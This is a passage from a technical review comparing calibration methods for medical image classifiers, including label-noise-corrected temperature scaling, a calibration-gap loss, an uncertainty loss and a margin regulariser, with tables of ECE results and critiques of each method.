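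| Collection | No scaling | Temperature scaling, correct labels | Temperature scaling, corrupted labels | Corrected method, corrupted labels | Predicted error from corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 4.5% | 1.4% | 11.8% | 1.3% | 13 points |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 1.7% | 0.6% | 16.5% | 1.4% | 18 points |
| PathMNIST | 11.5% | 2.3% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 17 points |

Ordinary temperature scaling did worse than no scaling on all three, by roughly the amount the formula predicts. The corrected method did nearly as well as temperature scaling with the right labels. Among the methods aimed at medical data, this is the clearest gain over ordinary temperature scaling, and it comes from a direct comparison on the same networks.

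In this test, however, Penso gave the method the true error rate. In a second test, Penso also corrupted the training labels, and the method had to use error rates estimated during training. It still worked on PathMNIST, and on HAM10000 with up to 10% wrong labels. With 20% wrong labels on HAM10000, its ECE was 5.4%, which was better than ordinary temperature scaling (12.3%) but worse than no calibration (3.5%). On ChestX-ray14 with 5% wrong labels, its ECE was 12.9%, compared with 5.7% for ordinary temperature scaling and 4.3% for the same method given the true error rates. Penso attributes the failure to class imbalance, since more than 60% of these X-rays show no finding and there is no reliable way to estimate the error rates for such data. Many hospital collections are as imbalanced as ChestX-ray14. When the "no finding" class was removed, the corrected method again did better than ordinary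 temperature scaling.

The assumption about where the errors fall may matter even more. The formula treats a label error as equally likely on every image of a class, but experts make most of their errors on difficult images. Suppose half the predictions have 95% confidence and 2% wrong labels, and the other half have 65% confidence and 38% wrong labels. Both halves are perfectly calibrated, and the average error rate is 20%. The formula would estimate an accuracy of 122% for the first half, which the method caps at 100%, and 56% for the second. No single temperature can raise confidence in the first half and lower it in the second, and a more flexible method that did so would make the network's calibration worse.

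The correction also magnifies chance error. With two classes and 20% wrong labels, it divides by 0.6, so a chance error of 3 points in the observed accuracy becomes 5 points. With 40% wrong labels, the same error becomes 15 points. As expected, Penso found that results varied less as the calibration set grew.

The formula would apply equally to mislabelled photographs, since nothing in it is specific to medical images. Mislabelling is more common in medical images, but the method still corrects for it with a single temperature.

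### Adding the calibration gap to the loss

The earliest of the losses proposed for medical classifiers attacks overconfidence directly. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*, add a penalty to cross-entropy for each batch of training images:

L = cross-entropy + β · |accuracy of the batch − average confidence of the batch|

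If 56 of 64 images in a batch are classified correctly (87.5%) and the average confidence is 95%, the penalty is 0.075 · β. Training can reduce the penalty only by changing the confidences, because accuracy changes in steps and provides no gradient. The penalty compares averages over the whole batch, so overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others, as in an ECE with a single bin.

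Liang and colleagues compared the new loss with temperature scaling on four medical image datasets. They used four convolutional networks, each with fixed ImageNet features and a small trained classifier on top. The table gives the average ECE over the four networks.

| Collection | Cross-entropy | Temperature scaling | New loss | Networks on which the new loss beat temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
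| Head CT, bleeding or not | 1.86% | 4.00% | 1.04% | 4 of 4 |
| Mammography | 19.95% | 4.40% | 7.37% | 1 of 4 |
| Children's chest X-rays | 15.44% | 5.21% | 2.75% | 4 of 4 |
| Colorectal tissue, 8 classes | 3.00% | 3.47% | 2.63% | 4 of 4 |
| All | 10.06% | 4.27% | 3.45% | 13 of 16 |

The new loss did better on average, but more than half of its advantage comes from one network, a DenseNet on head CT whose ECE rose from 1.0% to 8.1% after temperature scaling. With 674,257 images in the collection, a fitted temperature should leave a well-calibrated network almost unchanged, so the fit probably went wrong. The tissue test set has only 1,000 images, so chance alone could produce an ECE of up to about 2.5%, and the differences there are weak evidence. On mammograms, where the networks were most overconfident, temperature scaling had the lower ECE on three of the four networks, and the new loss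 reduced accuracy on three of the four.

The tuning was also uneven. Liang and colleagues say that β has to be chosen for each model. They show test results for six values but don't describe a separate set of images for choosing among them. If they picked the best value from the test results, they gave the new loss six chances to score well and temperature scaling only one.

One paper proposing a calibration method for medical images left label smoothing, mixup and other training methods out of its comparison because earlier studies had found them no better than temperature scaling. Those studies relied mostly on everyday photographs, so the paper assumed that the ranking of the general methods also holds for medical images.

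Whether the penalty helps may also depend on their setup. It restrains confidence only while accuracy on the training images is below 100%. Once a large network memorises its training set, the penalty pulls its confidence up to 100%. The small classifier on fixed features could not memorise its training images as easily. A hospital that trains a whole network on a few thousand images might get no benefit.

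### A boundary between confidence and uncertainty

Xu and colleagues' two-temperature method, which raised ECE on chest X-rays, was designed for use after training with a new loss. They use Bayesian networks and measure uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction. Confidence limits how much this entropy can vary. With three classes and a confidence of 90%, it ranges from 0.325, when the remaining 10% all goes to one class, to 0.394, when the other two classes share it equally.

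The loss sets a confidence threshold, 90% in the chest X-ray experiment, and treats each training image in one of four ways.

| Prediction | Confidence above 90% | Confidence of 90% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Lower the entropy to its minimum | Raise the confidence towards 90% |
| Wrong | Lower the confidence towards 90% | Raise the entropy to its maximum |

Xu and colleagues' loss is meant to let doctors tell right answers from wrong ones by how certain the network is. This aim differs from calibration, and the two conflict when there are only two classes. The minimum and maximum entropy are then identical, so the entropy parts of the loss disappear, and the two remaining parts both push confidence towards 90%. Without cross-entropy, the loss would be lowest if every prediction had 90% confidence, even in a group of images where the network is right 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues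 keep cross-entropy in the total, which works against this. They tested only tasks with three, five and seven classes, so the conflict did not arise in full, but many medical tasks have two classes.

Their main measure is the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

| Task | Accuracy, plain Bayesian network | Accuracy, new loss | Right and certain or wrong and uncertain, plain | Same share, new loss |
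|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 3 classes | 95% | 97% | 43% | 90% |
| Diabetic eye disease, 5 grades | 80% | 81% | 68% | 76% |
| Diabetic eye disease, a quarter of the training data | 70% | 76% | 68% | 76% |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 81% | 85% | 79% | 84% |

The largest gain, on chest X-rays, may have a simpler explanation. The plain network was 95% accurate but scored only 43% on this measure, so it must have been right yet uncertain on at least 52% of the images. It was probably underconfident, and a temperature below 1 might have corrected much of that without changing its accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried temperature scaling only on the network already trained with the new loss, not on the plain one. They also report no ECE for the plain networks, so their results don't show whether the new loss improved calibration in the usual sense.

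The chest X-ray task is also a weak test because its classes came from different sources. The pneumonia images came from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the COVID-19 images from another compilation, and the normal ones from ChestX-ray14. A network could reach high accuracy and low ECE by recognising the source of each image. Xu and colleagues say they cannot exclude such effects and do not present the result as diagnostic performance.

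On the retinal images, ECE after training with the new loss was 7.8% to 9.5%, depending on the amount of training data. The test set has 367 images, so chance could account for up to about 6 points of that if ECE was computed with 15 bins. The remaining miscalibration looks real, but its size is hard to measure.

### Widening the margin between classes

The most recent loss comes from the benchmark of vision-language models by Sharifdeen and colleagues. They traced the underconfidence on retinal photographs to the raw scores, in which the right class was often only slightly ahead of the others. Their multi-class margin regulariser adds two terms to cross-entropy:

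L = cross-entropy − α · μ + β · σ²

where μ is the average gap between the score of the true class and the scores of the other classes, and σ² is the variance of those gaps. The first term widens the gaps and the second keeps them similar in size. The team used α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 throughout.

Like label smoothing, the first term, −α · μ, adds a quantity to the loss that is proportional to the raw scores. Its effect is exactly that of training on labels smoothed with a negative strength. With five grades of eye disease and α = 0.1, the target becomes 1.10 for the true class and −0.025 for each of the others. No probability can reach 1.10, so the network's scores would grow without limit on images it classifies well, and the second term prevents this. Each term alone raised the ECE of one CLIP model on retinal images, from 4.4% to 5.5% and 6.4%, while the two together lowered it to 3.4%.

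This explains where the method works. Label smoothing raised ECE for every model on the retinal images and lowered it on tissue, and the reverse of label smoothing did the opposite. The table shows average ECE for some of the medical models, on data from the same collections as the tuning images and on outside data.

| Model and images | Home, baseline | Home, margin regulariser | Outside, baseline | Outside, margin regulariser |
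|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedCLIP, retina | 3.9% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 12.9% |
| QuiltNet, retina | 3.5% | 2.4% | 15.4% | 23.7% |
| BioMedCLIP, chest X-ray | 7.8% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| MedCLIP, chest X-ray | 24.0% | 20.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% |
| PLIP, tissue | 7.0% | 9.9% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| QuiltNet, tissue | 6.2% | 8.6% | 28.2% | 33.6% |

On the medical images it was built for, the margin regulariser had the lowest ECE of all the methods in 10 of the 12 settings. The two exceptions were the tissue settings, where overconfidence was more prominent and a method that raises confidence can only make it worse. Its success therefore depended on whether the model was underconfident or overconfident, and both kinds occur in medical imaging.

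In the benchmark, the margin regulariser's in-domain ECE was 2.2 points lower on average than temperature scaling's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). But the benchmark's temperature scaling results look unreliable, so this is weak evidence that the regulariser is better. Its average advantage over the baseline was 0.8 points and not significant (p = 0.09). The obvious alternative for an underconfident model is a properly fitted temperature below 1, and the benchmark doesn't show whether the regulariser would beat it.

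The advantage was less reliable on outside data. The margin regulariser had the lowest ECE in 4 of the 12 settings, and none of the paired comparisons with other methods was significant. On outside retinal images, it cut one CLIP model's ECE from 33.7% to 20.1% but raised QuiltNet's from 15.4% to 23.7%. QuiltNet's accuracy on those images also fell, from 40% with the baseline to 28%, so part of the rise in its ECE came from the extra mistakes.
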